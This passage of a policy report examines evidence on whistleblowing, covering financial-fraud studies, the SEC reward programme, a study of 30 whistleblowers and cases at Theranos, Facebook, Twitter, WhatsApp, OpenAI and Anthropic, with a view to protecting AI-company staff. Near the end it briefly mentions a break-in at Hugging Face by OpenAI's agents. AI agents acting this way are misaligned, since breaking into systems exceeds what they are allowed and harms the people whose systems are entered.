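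Wilde's sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. The complaints went to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles such cases as well as workplace safety. The sample therefore leaves out whistleblowers who faced no retaliation or didn't complain about it.

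Part of the improvement might have happened without the allegations. Employees are most likely to object when a company is behaving unusually badly, and most companies get somewhat better after an unusually bad year. Comparing them with other companies corrects for this only if the other companies were behaving about as badly at the start. Still, the improvement lasted long enough to suggest that the allegations had some effect.

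Deterrence theory predicts that companies will behave better because someone might report them, even before anyone does. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research that found this effect after Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010. It also describes earlier work in which American share prices rose relative to Canadian and global benchmarks around the main steps towards introducing the programme, apparently because investors expected it to do more good than harm. Companies that lobbied over the programme had weaker internal compliance systems than those that didn't.

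*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examined the first leak of customer information from a tax-haven bank. After the leak, depositors suddenly withdrew money from tax havens, and the market value of banks known to assist tax evasion fell sharply. Banks with no known ties to tax evasion did not lose market value. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects.

A single disclosure can therefore change behaviour at companies where nobody has reported anything. In AI, a detailed report of one skipped test could make managers at rival developers think detection is more likely. But AI managers have less to fear than the depositors, who had reason to fear prosecution themselves, while the law penalises only the managers' companies.

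Insiders seem to make law enforcement against individuals more effective. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) found that enforcement cases with a whistleblower ended in higher fines for companies and employees, and longer prison sentences for guilty executives, than cases without one. An insider can supply evidence of what an executive knew. But insiders may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier sentences even without their help.

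### When reporting costs less or pays more

The study closest to AI safety is about workplace hazards. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) looked at large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints about their workplaces with the safety regulator. The violations it found and the penalties it imposed also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were accurate. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls.

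This is strong evidence that fear of losing income keeps people quiet about danger as well as fraud. Lawmakers had not raised the benefits to encourage whistleblowing, so other whistleblower reforms are unlikely to explain the result. But inspectors can see a missing guard on a machine more easily than a missing test, and unemployment benefits are trivial to an engineer earning $557,000 a year. The equivalent for that engineer would be a guarantee of keeping their shares after blowing the whistle.

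*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied rewards under the False Claims Act, using more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions had increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in the regions those courts covered. It compared the change in lawsuits in those regions with the change elsewhere over the same period.

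Higher rewards led to 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. It joined a slightly larger share of cases, and a slightly larger share settled. If rewards had mainly attracted worthless claims, the department would probably have dropped more cases quickly.

Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing did not fall. This bears on another fear among critics of rewards, that employees will stop warning their employers first. It is also reassuring about the risk in Iwasaki's model, in which very large rewards lead people to stay silent until the harm is done. But the researchers could not observe complaints that companies settled without a lawsuit, so they can't rule out that such complaints fell.

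An increase of 6.9% is small, but the decisions improved an existing reward. AI safety has no such reward, and creating one might have a larger effect. The findings also have little bearing on breaches that cost the government no money.

The same study examined outcomes for up to 1,168 whistleblowers. According to their lawsuits, most companies ignored the reported problem, and only 6% opened an internal investigation. More than a third of the whistleblowers reported being fired, and only 21% reported no retaliation. People suing their employer have reason to stress how badly it treated them, and employees whose companies fix the problem have less reason to sue.

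The long-term consequences look milder. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job in about a year. For 52%, the new job was at least as good as the old one, although 35% changed industry. Dey and colleagues also found that whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% ($5,500 to $6,500) lower than that of coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. Their expected reward averaged about $140,000, enough to cover more than twenty years of such losses.

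These income figures probably understate the harm. They are estimates based on the median income in each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss. Rewards also vary widely around the average, with some whistleblowers winning millions and others nothing.

The finances look worse for an AI engineer. A loss of 8.6% on pay of $557,000 is about $48,000 a year, so a $140,000 reward would cover about three years of lost pay. It would equal only 7% of the $2 million in shares that the programmer in the skipped-test example stood to lose.

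### The SEC's reward programme and its tips

The SEC programme is the usual model for proposals to reward AI whistleblowers. It pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties collected when their information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That total doesn't show how much whistleblowers added, since the SEC might have discovered some of the violations without them.

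In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and awarded over $255 million to 47 people. In 2025, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, the lowest award total since 2017 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). In the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, it denied all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). Awards then recovered to more than $158 million, paid to 65 people, by the end of September 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

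Rewards vary too much for someone deciding whether to report to count on one. In the 2025 financial year, the SEC also turned down 275 claimants, more than five for each person it paid. Payment depends on what the agency collects, and one whistleblower that year who had saved investigators a great deal of time and earned an award received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any of the penalty.

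There was about one award for every 530 tips in 2024, but a tip that earned no award that year may still have been useful. Cases take years, so most of that year's awards went to people who had reported earlier, and even a useful tip earns nothing if the penalty is $1 million or less.

The number of tips is also misleading, because two people sent about 12,000 of them in 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Without theirs, the number rose by more than a third, from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, while the total including theirs rose by only 8%.

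Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC has 30 to 50 staff to sift tips. If 40 people do this, 27,000 tips a year come to 675 each, or almost three every working day, on top of any follow-up. Staff can presumably recognise tips from the two prolific senders quickly, but the other 15,000 still leave each person with three every two working days. The SEC's workforce shrank by 17% during the 2025 financial year, according to Outten & Golden (2026), while tips, complaints and referrals from all sources rose by almost 19% to a record 53,753 (Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*).

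An AI whistleblower office would have far fewer companies to watch, and few people work on their most advanced models. But anyone who has had an alarming conversation with a chatbot could also send the office a tip. A separate channel for people who can show that they work or have worked for a developer would keep their reports from waiting behind thousands of others. The office could still accept tips from the public and read them more slowly.

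Some of the SEC's whistleblower rules would suit AI well. The agency can pay people who took part in the wrongdoing, so the programmer who deleted the check could still receive an award. It may reduce such awards, as it did four times in 2025. It cut eight other awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report, which discourages people from staying silent until a breach has grown. The SEC can also pay more to people who first used their company's internal channel. It permanently bars people who repeatedly file frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025.

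An award program for AI whistleblowers modeled on the SEC's would have to drop the $1 million threshold. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and California's SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at exactly that amount. A person who reported a single skipped test would therefore receive no award, however serious the danger.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied how whistleblowers think and what they go through, which court records and tip counts rarely show. They randomly selected 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic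 sources.

Some figures are ranges because the sources left details unclear. For example, 17 of the whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is 57% to 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
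| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside it | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Employers often try to discredit whistleblowers by saying they have a grudge. At least a third of these whistleblowers had one, and their reports were still good enough to become famous.

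Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, but nearly all eventually reported externally. One likely reason is that internal reports failed, as companies' responses in the False Claims Act cases suggest. At least 40% had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their reports. Fears of retaliation and of colleagues' disapproval were about as common.

The ranges account only for missing information, not for the small sample, which adds much more uncertainty. If 17 of 30 randomly chosen whistleblowers suffered retaliation, the true rate among all similar cases could plausibly be between about 39% and 73%.

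Case selection is a bigger problem, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became well known. If moral motives were just as common among people who stayed silent, the 87% could not explain why some people speak. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by recording what colleagues who stayed silent had faced, but those records were too sparse to publish.

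Selecting famous cases biases some findings more than others. The 13% anonymity rate is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general, because an anonymous source makes a weaker news story. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 37% of the employees who exposed a fraud hid their names. The retaliation figures may be too high, because a dismissed employee makes a better story than one whom the company thanked. The finding that whistleblowers move from internal to external reporting is more reliable, since Beri and Baker cite another study that found the same pattern without selecting famous cases.

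They make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. Grouped together, these depend on the 30 cases to very different degrees:

| Recommendation | What the 30 cases add | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty | Very little, because only four could have earned such a reward | More lawsuits when False Claims Act rewards rose; more employee whistleblowers in healthcare |
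| Set penalties higher than the gain from a breach | Nothing | The theory of deterrence |
| Ban retaliation | At least 17 people suffered it | High rates in two other samples; more safety complaints when job loss costs less |
| Offer witness protection after threats of violence | At least four people received death threats | Little |
| Accept anonymous tips and guard identities | A misleadingly low figure | More than a third of employees who exposed large frauds hid their names |
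| Hire enough staff to process tips | Nothing | The SEC's workload |
| Publicise the office, build trust and give advice | At least 12 people doubted that anyone would act | AI staff who didn't know their company's policy or trust the government to act |

The case for rewards, protection, anonymity and adequate staff holds despite the selection problem because better evidence supports them. The case for witness protection is the weakest. Some of the threatened whistleblowers had taken on a bank or a government, and none of the 30 cases shows that AI staff face similar danger. But offering witness protection would cost little if few people needed it.

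A law that protects only people who report internally first would have excluded half of the whistleblowers in the dataset. One that denies protection to anyone who took part in the wrongdoing would have excluded between a fifth and a third of them. The typical whistleblower was 45 and well established in a large organisation. AI developers employ many people who are younger and have less savings or reputation to fall back on, so they may find it harder to take the same risk.

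### The breaches missing from the data

These studies all start with wrongdoing that somebody reported or discovered. If employees expose one promised test that AI companies skipped in a year, the public record contains one breach, whether the companies skipped ten tests or a hundred. The probability of detection is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second, and that difference may affect a manager's decision to skip a test.

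Fraud researchers have some chance of finding what whistleblowers miss, because false accounts eventually conflict with the cash in the bank, and a company that has exaggerated its profits may have to correct them or collapse. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure. The frauds entered the sample through lawsuits, which lawyers routinely file after a sharp fall. A skipped safety test can happen without any money changing hands, so a dataset built from such lawsuits could omit it.

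Researchers could estimate how often employees report wrongdoing by auditing a random sample of releases, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Suppose auditors asked for the raw results of every promised test and found 20 tests that companies had never run. If employees had already reported five of those 20, the reporting rate would be an estimated 25%. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire could collect these figures if their contracts let them choose the releases and publish the totals.

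## Cases from technology firms outside AI development

A count of exposed frauds leaves out most of what happens between an insider noticing a problem and an official acting on it. Four cases from technology companies show those steps: the blood-testing start-up Theranos, Facebook, Twitter and the messaging service WhatsApp. In each case, insiders accused the company of presenting its product as safer or more reliable than its staff knew it was, much like the slide that read "safety evaluation complete" when the weapons test had been skipped.

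All four cases drew national attention, which most reports never do, so they can't show how often reporting works. They can show how a report gets passed on and where it stalls.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion, and it was selling tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined in 2013, soon after university. In the laboratory, Cheung saw the company's own testing device repeatedly fail its quality checks and colleagues throw out inconvenient readings until it passed.

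Shultz also found that Theranos left its own device out of a required outside check, which is even closer to a skipped safety test. American laboratories must periodically analyse samples from an outside body, which checks their answers, and must handle those samples in the same way as patients' blood. Theranos used its device for some patients but analysed the samples on conventional machines from other manufacturers, so good scores on the samples were no evidence that the device worked.

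Both employees complained internally. Cheung went to Ramesh Balwani, the company's president. Shultz emailed Holmes, but Balwani answered, insulting him repeatedly and saying that Shultz was getting a reply only because of his grandfather. The grandfather, former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the Theranos board. Tyler Shultz also took his concerns to him, but he believed Holmes. A detailed warning therefore reached a director and made no difference. Both employees resigned in the spring of 2014.

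Shultz had already written under a false name to New York's laboratory regulator, where an official told him the practice he described sounded like cheating. No public action followed. He and Cheung later talked to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter who was also getting information from the former laboratory director. In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies laboratories, and inspectors arrived that month. In January 2016, the agency warned that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In July, it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years.

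Theranos dismissed Carreyrou's sources as inexperienced and disgruntled. But in 2016 it withdrew two years of results from its device and closed its laboratories, and in 2018 it dissolved. Holmes testified at her trial that she had believed in the technology. In January 2022 the jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, probably because she had dealt with investors herself and had never met the patients. She received more than 11 years in prison. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients, and he received almost 13 years.

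Theranos's lawyers threatened both whistleblowers, Shultz and Cheung, with legal action, and private investigators watched them. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his lawyers. He and Cheung later founded a nonprofit to promote ethics among start-ups.

### Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on political misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network before she left the company in May 2021. The pages included research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

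Haugen says that she raised problems inside the company, though she does not seem to have made a formal complaint. Researchers had already raised problems too, and many of the pages she gave to the Wall Street Journal were warnings they had written for their managers. The Journal began publishing stories about the documents in September 2021. Haugen also filed complaints with the SEC, accusing Facebook of misleading its investors, and testified to the Senate that October.

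Facebook replied that the press had misread small surveys. It said that for most of the problems the surveys covered, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit ahead of safety. But Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first story about teenagers.

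The SEC has never publicly acted on Haugen's complaints, but state attorneys general announced a joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021, citing the reports about Facebook's research. Twenty-nine states sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in 2023. The case reached trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026.

Another insider, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, was the leading witness in a trial against the company. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports his testimony that Meta's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety. Just before the trial, Meta asked the judge for sanctions that would have kept a whistleblower off the stand. She refused, calling the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

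Meta settled in the trial's second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to New Jersey's attorney general, cited by CyberInsider. The higher figure is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to cap teenagers' daily use. It described the deal as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens", according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Virginia's attorney general described Meta's conduct as years of intentional deception.

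OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Meta must accept an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general.

It is hard to say how much of this Haugen caused. Attorneys general from 44 states and territories had urged Facebook to drop the children's version of Instagram in May 2021, before anyone outside the company had seen her documents, and once the states sued, they could demand documents from the company themselves. She probably made the investigation start sooner and told the investigators what to ask for. Zuckerberg still runs the company. Facebook never sued Haugen. She told an interviewer that she could afford to speak because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

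### Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker often called Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, after intruders had taken over the accounts of several celebrities and politicians. He concluded that thousands of employees could reach sensitive systems and that Twitter was breaking a 2011 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to protect users' data. He reported this to executives as part of his job. According to Zatko, management then gave a board committee a misleadingly positive account of the company's security, and the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him in January 2022 while he was trying to correct that account.

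Twitter said that it had fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was full of inaccuracies. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the company had nonetheless agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million to settle a dispute over his lost pay. The settlement required confidentiality but allowed him to speak to Congress and government agencies. In July he sent complaints to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department, and in August the press published them.

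He told senators that September that Twitter's executives didn't know what data they had or where it was, so "employees need to have too much access to too much data" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*). None of the agencies has announced a penalty based on his complaints. In May 2022, before he filed them, the FTC made Twitter pay $150 million for misusing phone numbers.

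Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, made the most immediate use of the disclosure by adding Zatko's allegations to his case. He bought the company anyway in October, at the original price, and dismissed Agrawal the same day. Several of the people responsible for security and privacy resigned within weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether Twitter ever fixed the weaknesses Zatko described. Zatko later took senior technical posts in the federal government.

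### WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp, another Meta company, in 2021. He alleges that a security exercise showed that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' personal data without leaving a trace, in breach of a 2020 FTC order. He also alleges that hijackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day, and that WhatsApp had only ten engineers working on security.

No one in these four cases reported internally for longer than Baig. By his account, he raised the problem with his superiors five times in his first year and then presented it to a group of executives. In January 2024 he wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's top lawyer, accusing the central security team of falsifying reports. He says that in one of the meetings, WhatsApp's head of public policy worried aloud that the company could face the same consequences as "Mudge to Twitter", a reference to Zatko. If that is true, Zatko's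 disclosure had at least alarmed an executive at another company, though apparently not enough for the company to hire more engineers.

In November 2024, Baig complained to the SEC about security and to OSHA about retaliation. Meta told him in February 2025 that he would lose his job, and he sued in September.

Baig's supervisor had praised his work, but gave him his first negative feedback three days after his first disclosure. Meta dismissed him less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about the SEC complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). WhatsApp says he was a poor performer who spread "distorted claims". It also says he was a software engineering manager with several security staff ranked above him, not the head of security he calls himself.

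WhatsApp also gave CyberScoop copies of OSHA's letters rejecting Baig's complaint. The agency saw no likely link between his reports and his treatment, mainly because managers had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance. That reasoning is weaker if, as Baig claims, the bad reviews were retaliation.

A federal judge dismissed Baig's lawsuit against Meta in March 2026 but let him try again. He had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders. The judge found that his security reports did not concern internal accounting controls (Law360, *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*) and that he had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). An employee can therefore spend three years reporting the breach of a federal order and still have no protection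 if he sues under a statute written for a different kind of wrong. California's section 1102.5, which covers breaches of any federal law or rule, looks like a closer fit.

Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. Meta argues that he still hasn't shown that the managers who punished him knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Having to show this would be a problem for anyone who reports confidentially, because limiting who at the company knows about a report lowers the risk of retaliation but also makes retaliation harder to prove.

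### A published book and a silenced author

Meta has also shown that a company can restrict a former employee's speech after her account is public. Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy until 2017, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta called the book a mix of old news and false accusations, and said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. It then invoked her severance agreement, which contained a non-disparagement clause and required disputes to go to a private arbitrator. Within days of publication, the arbitrator enforced the agreement by ordering her to stop promoting the book, without deciding whether what she had written was true.

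The order bound Wynn-Williams but not her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. According to Transformer, when she appeared on stage in London that autumn, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

Meta has claimed $50,000 for each breach of the contract, according to The News International's *Former Meta employees sues company, says it is trying to silence her* (2026). At that rate, sixteen critical remarks would cost her more than the $780,000 she received for signing.

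She sued in federal court in June 2026, claiming that Meta had violated her right to free speech. The argument is difficult because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Meta answers that she agreed to arbitration when she took the money, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The AI whistleblower bills in Congress would not help the author of a similar book about an AI developer, because they don't cover disclosures to the public.

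### What went with real change

| | Theranos | Facebook | Twitter | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule allegedly broken | Laboratory standards; fraud law | Consumer protection and children's privacy law | FTC order | FTC order |
| Strongest official action | Laboratory certificate revoked; two prison sentences | Settlement of at least $12.1 billion | Senate hearing | None on security |
| People with a clear loss to sue over | Investors, Walgreens, patients | Families, school districts | Few | Few |
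| Change in the company | Closed | Limits on teenage use; outside auditor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Top executives | Imprisoned | Kept their posts | Lost them in a takeover | Kept their posts |
| Whistleblower | Legal threats and costs | Had already left; not sued | Fired, then paid about $7 million | Fired; claim undecided |

Every case involved an alleged breach of the law, so that does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Documents do not distinguish them either, since Zatko had plenty and Baig describes years of written reports. Documents seem to matter earlier, in getting anyone to listen. In a separate lawsuit, WhatsApp users relied on unnamed whistleblowers to allege that Meta can read their encrypted messages. The judge dismissed it because the complaint lacked detail about how the whistleblowers knew this, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy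 suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*, and the users filed a new version in August 2026.

The cases differed more in what officials could do and whether they did it. The laboratory agency could inspect Theranos without waiting for a lawsuit and revoke the certificate its whole business depended on. The states could sue Meta for billions. The FTC had power over Twitter but did not visibly use it in response to Zatko's evidence. In Baig's case, OSHA and the judge considered only how he was treated, and nobody has publicly ruled on whether 1,500 engineers could copy users' data.

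It also mattered whether victims could describe the harm. Investors could say how much money they had lost on Theranos, and parents could describe what had happened to their children. But a Twitter user whose data too many employees could see may never learn whether anyone looked at it.

Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and two of the cases may not be over. Baig's lawsuit is only about fifteen months old. At the same point after Haugen's documents appeared, the states had not yet sued Meta, and the company had paid nothing over the documents.

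Public attention was the easiest result to get and the least informative. Haugen and Zatko both had front-page stories and a Senate hearing within weeks of going public. Enforcement took four months in Cheung's case, counting from the letter to the agency's public warning, and almost five years in Haugen's. It is rarer still for a company to change how it treats the next person who reports. One example followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which Christopher Wylie exposed in 2018. More than seven years later, *Meta Will Pay $190M, Change Policies To End $8B Privacy Suit* (Konnath, 2025) reported that Meta had agreed to strengthen its whistleblower programme as part of a proposed $190 million settlement of a lawsuit over the scandal.

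The skipped weapons test would most resemble the Twitter case. The programmer would have documents and could point to a breach of SB 53, but nobody would yet have suffered a loss. California's attorney general has no certificate to revoke and can seek only a capped fine. The outcome could be different if the company's executives had also knowingly misled investors about the test, because prosecutors could then try to bring the kind of charge that sent Holmes to prison.

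## Cases from AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Employees of AI developers have spoken out many times since 2024, but mostly about contracts, dismissals and the future of the technology. They have seldom publicly reported specific failures, such as a company not running a test it had promised. Of the four best-known episodes, three concern OpenAI and one Anthropic. OpenAI attracts more press attention than most of its rivals, so the count doesn't show that it treats critics worse.

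### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning the equity they had gradually earned the right to keep by staying. Equity makes up much of an OpenAI employee's pay, and people who leave a company normally keep whatever has vested. But OpenAI's paperwork let it cancel the vested equity of anyone who didn't sign a release within 60 days, and the release contained the non-disparagement clause.

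Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth, and had no prospect of a reward. The programmer in the skipped-test example stood to lose about as much.

The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. People sign long documents they haven't read, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew. Under a rule like the British one for senior bankers, though, he might have had to show what he had done to find out. Within a week of the first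 article, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested equity and released most former employees from the clause. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

The threat may have deterred criticism even though OpenAI never carried it out. Someone who left in 2023 couldn't know that the company would back down a year later, and nobody can count the criticisms that former employees withheld.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced in full. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 withheld their names. They argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell anyone. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, in their view, because it concentrates on illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks. They asked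 companies to

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets; and
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

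OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. It had already largely met the first request. The last request is the hardest for an employer to accept, because it would let staff decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. Of the laws and bills that protect AI staff, only the European directive comes close to meeting it.

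The letter proposed rules and did not disclose a breach, so it wasn't whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense. But Kokotajlo did disclose a breach when he told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India, through Bing, without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review releases. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed it after the article appeared. Few public disclosures by AI staff resemble the skipped weapons test so closely. The disclosure had little visible effect, perhaps because the Bing test was more than a year old by then and no law had required either company to consult the board.

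In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and required them to give up any whistleblower reward. This was whistleblowing, since insiders reported a possibly illegal practice to an agency that could penalise it. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action. Senator Grassley, whose office had received the whistleblowers' letter, introduced his AI whistleblower bill in May 2025.

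No other episode changed a company's conduct so clearly, but this complaint had advantages that complaints about safety rarely have. Anyone could check it by reading the contract. Every employee with equity had a reason to want the clause removed, even those not worried about AI, and removing it was much easier for OpenAI than delaying a launch.

Better contracts did not necessarily make it easier to speak. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He also said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

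### A dismissal with two explanations

Ryan Beiermeister led the team at OpenAI that wrote rules for how people may use its products. She opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. According to the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story in February 2026, she worried that it would harm some users and that OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers out.

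OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation false. OpenAI postponed adult mode in March, but no public information links the delay to her objections.

It is debatable whether she was a whistleblower. An executive who argues against a launch is doing her job, and the company is entitled to overrule her. But if she warned that the safeguards for teenagers didn't work, she was reporting a serious danger to people who could act on it, which fits the wider definition of whistleblowing.

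Outsiders also can't tell why she lost her job. She may have discriminated, and OpenAI would have dismissed anyone for it. OpenAI may have punished her discrimination more harshly because she had opposed the launch. Or the complaint may have been unfounded and given the company an excuse to dismiss her. The last two would be retaliation, but the company would announce the dismissal in the same words in all three cases.

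Suppose 100 executives each oppose a launch at their company. Their employers fire three for misconduct they did commit and another three on a pretext. Someone who reads about the six dismissals sees an allegation of misconduct and a denial in every case, and has no better than an even chance of guessing right about any one of them.

Internal records might settle the question by showing whether the complaint about her came before or after she objected to adult mode, whether its investigators knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of something similar. The company holds nearly all of this evidence and has a decent reason to keep it private. Whoever complained of discrimination was also making a protected report, and publishing the details could deter others from reporting discrimination.

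California's rules on the burden of proof would help her only if she first showed, as section 1102.5 requires, that she had reported what she reasonably believed was a breach of the law. Opposing a product is not enough. The 90-day presumption of retaliation has the same condition. SB 53 wouldn't cover her concerns either, because its catastrophic risks don't include sexual content. An employee in her position would have a much stronger case with a dated memo naming the law that the launch might break.

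### A warning about extinction

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he gave up his equity to raise the alarm. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed him, and Marks wrote that human extinction could come "in the next few years".

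Anthropic's leaders have long described advanced AI as potentially catastrophic, so the company had less to rebut than OpenAI did in its disputes, and the two employees who supported Coxon were not contradicting their employer about the danger. Their openness shows that Anthropic's staff could discuss extinction in public, but not that they could safely report it if the company skipped a test.

In his resignation post, Coxon described what people in the industry believe. He did not expose a breach, and the post contained nothing for an investigator to inspect. A rival's accident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, contributed to his decision to resign, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

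Near and Miceli's definition covers immoral practices as well as illegal ones, and someone who thinks AI may kill everyone could reasonably call it immoral to build. That is an argument for counting Coxon as a whistleblower, but whistleblowers disclose something, and Anthropic had not hidden its view of the danger. He added evidence of how strongly the staff held that view and how soon they expected trouble. By early October, he had repeated his warning in testimony, and some news coverage was calling him a whistleblower.

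Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of his post. They mostly turned to existing ideas. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted their bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

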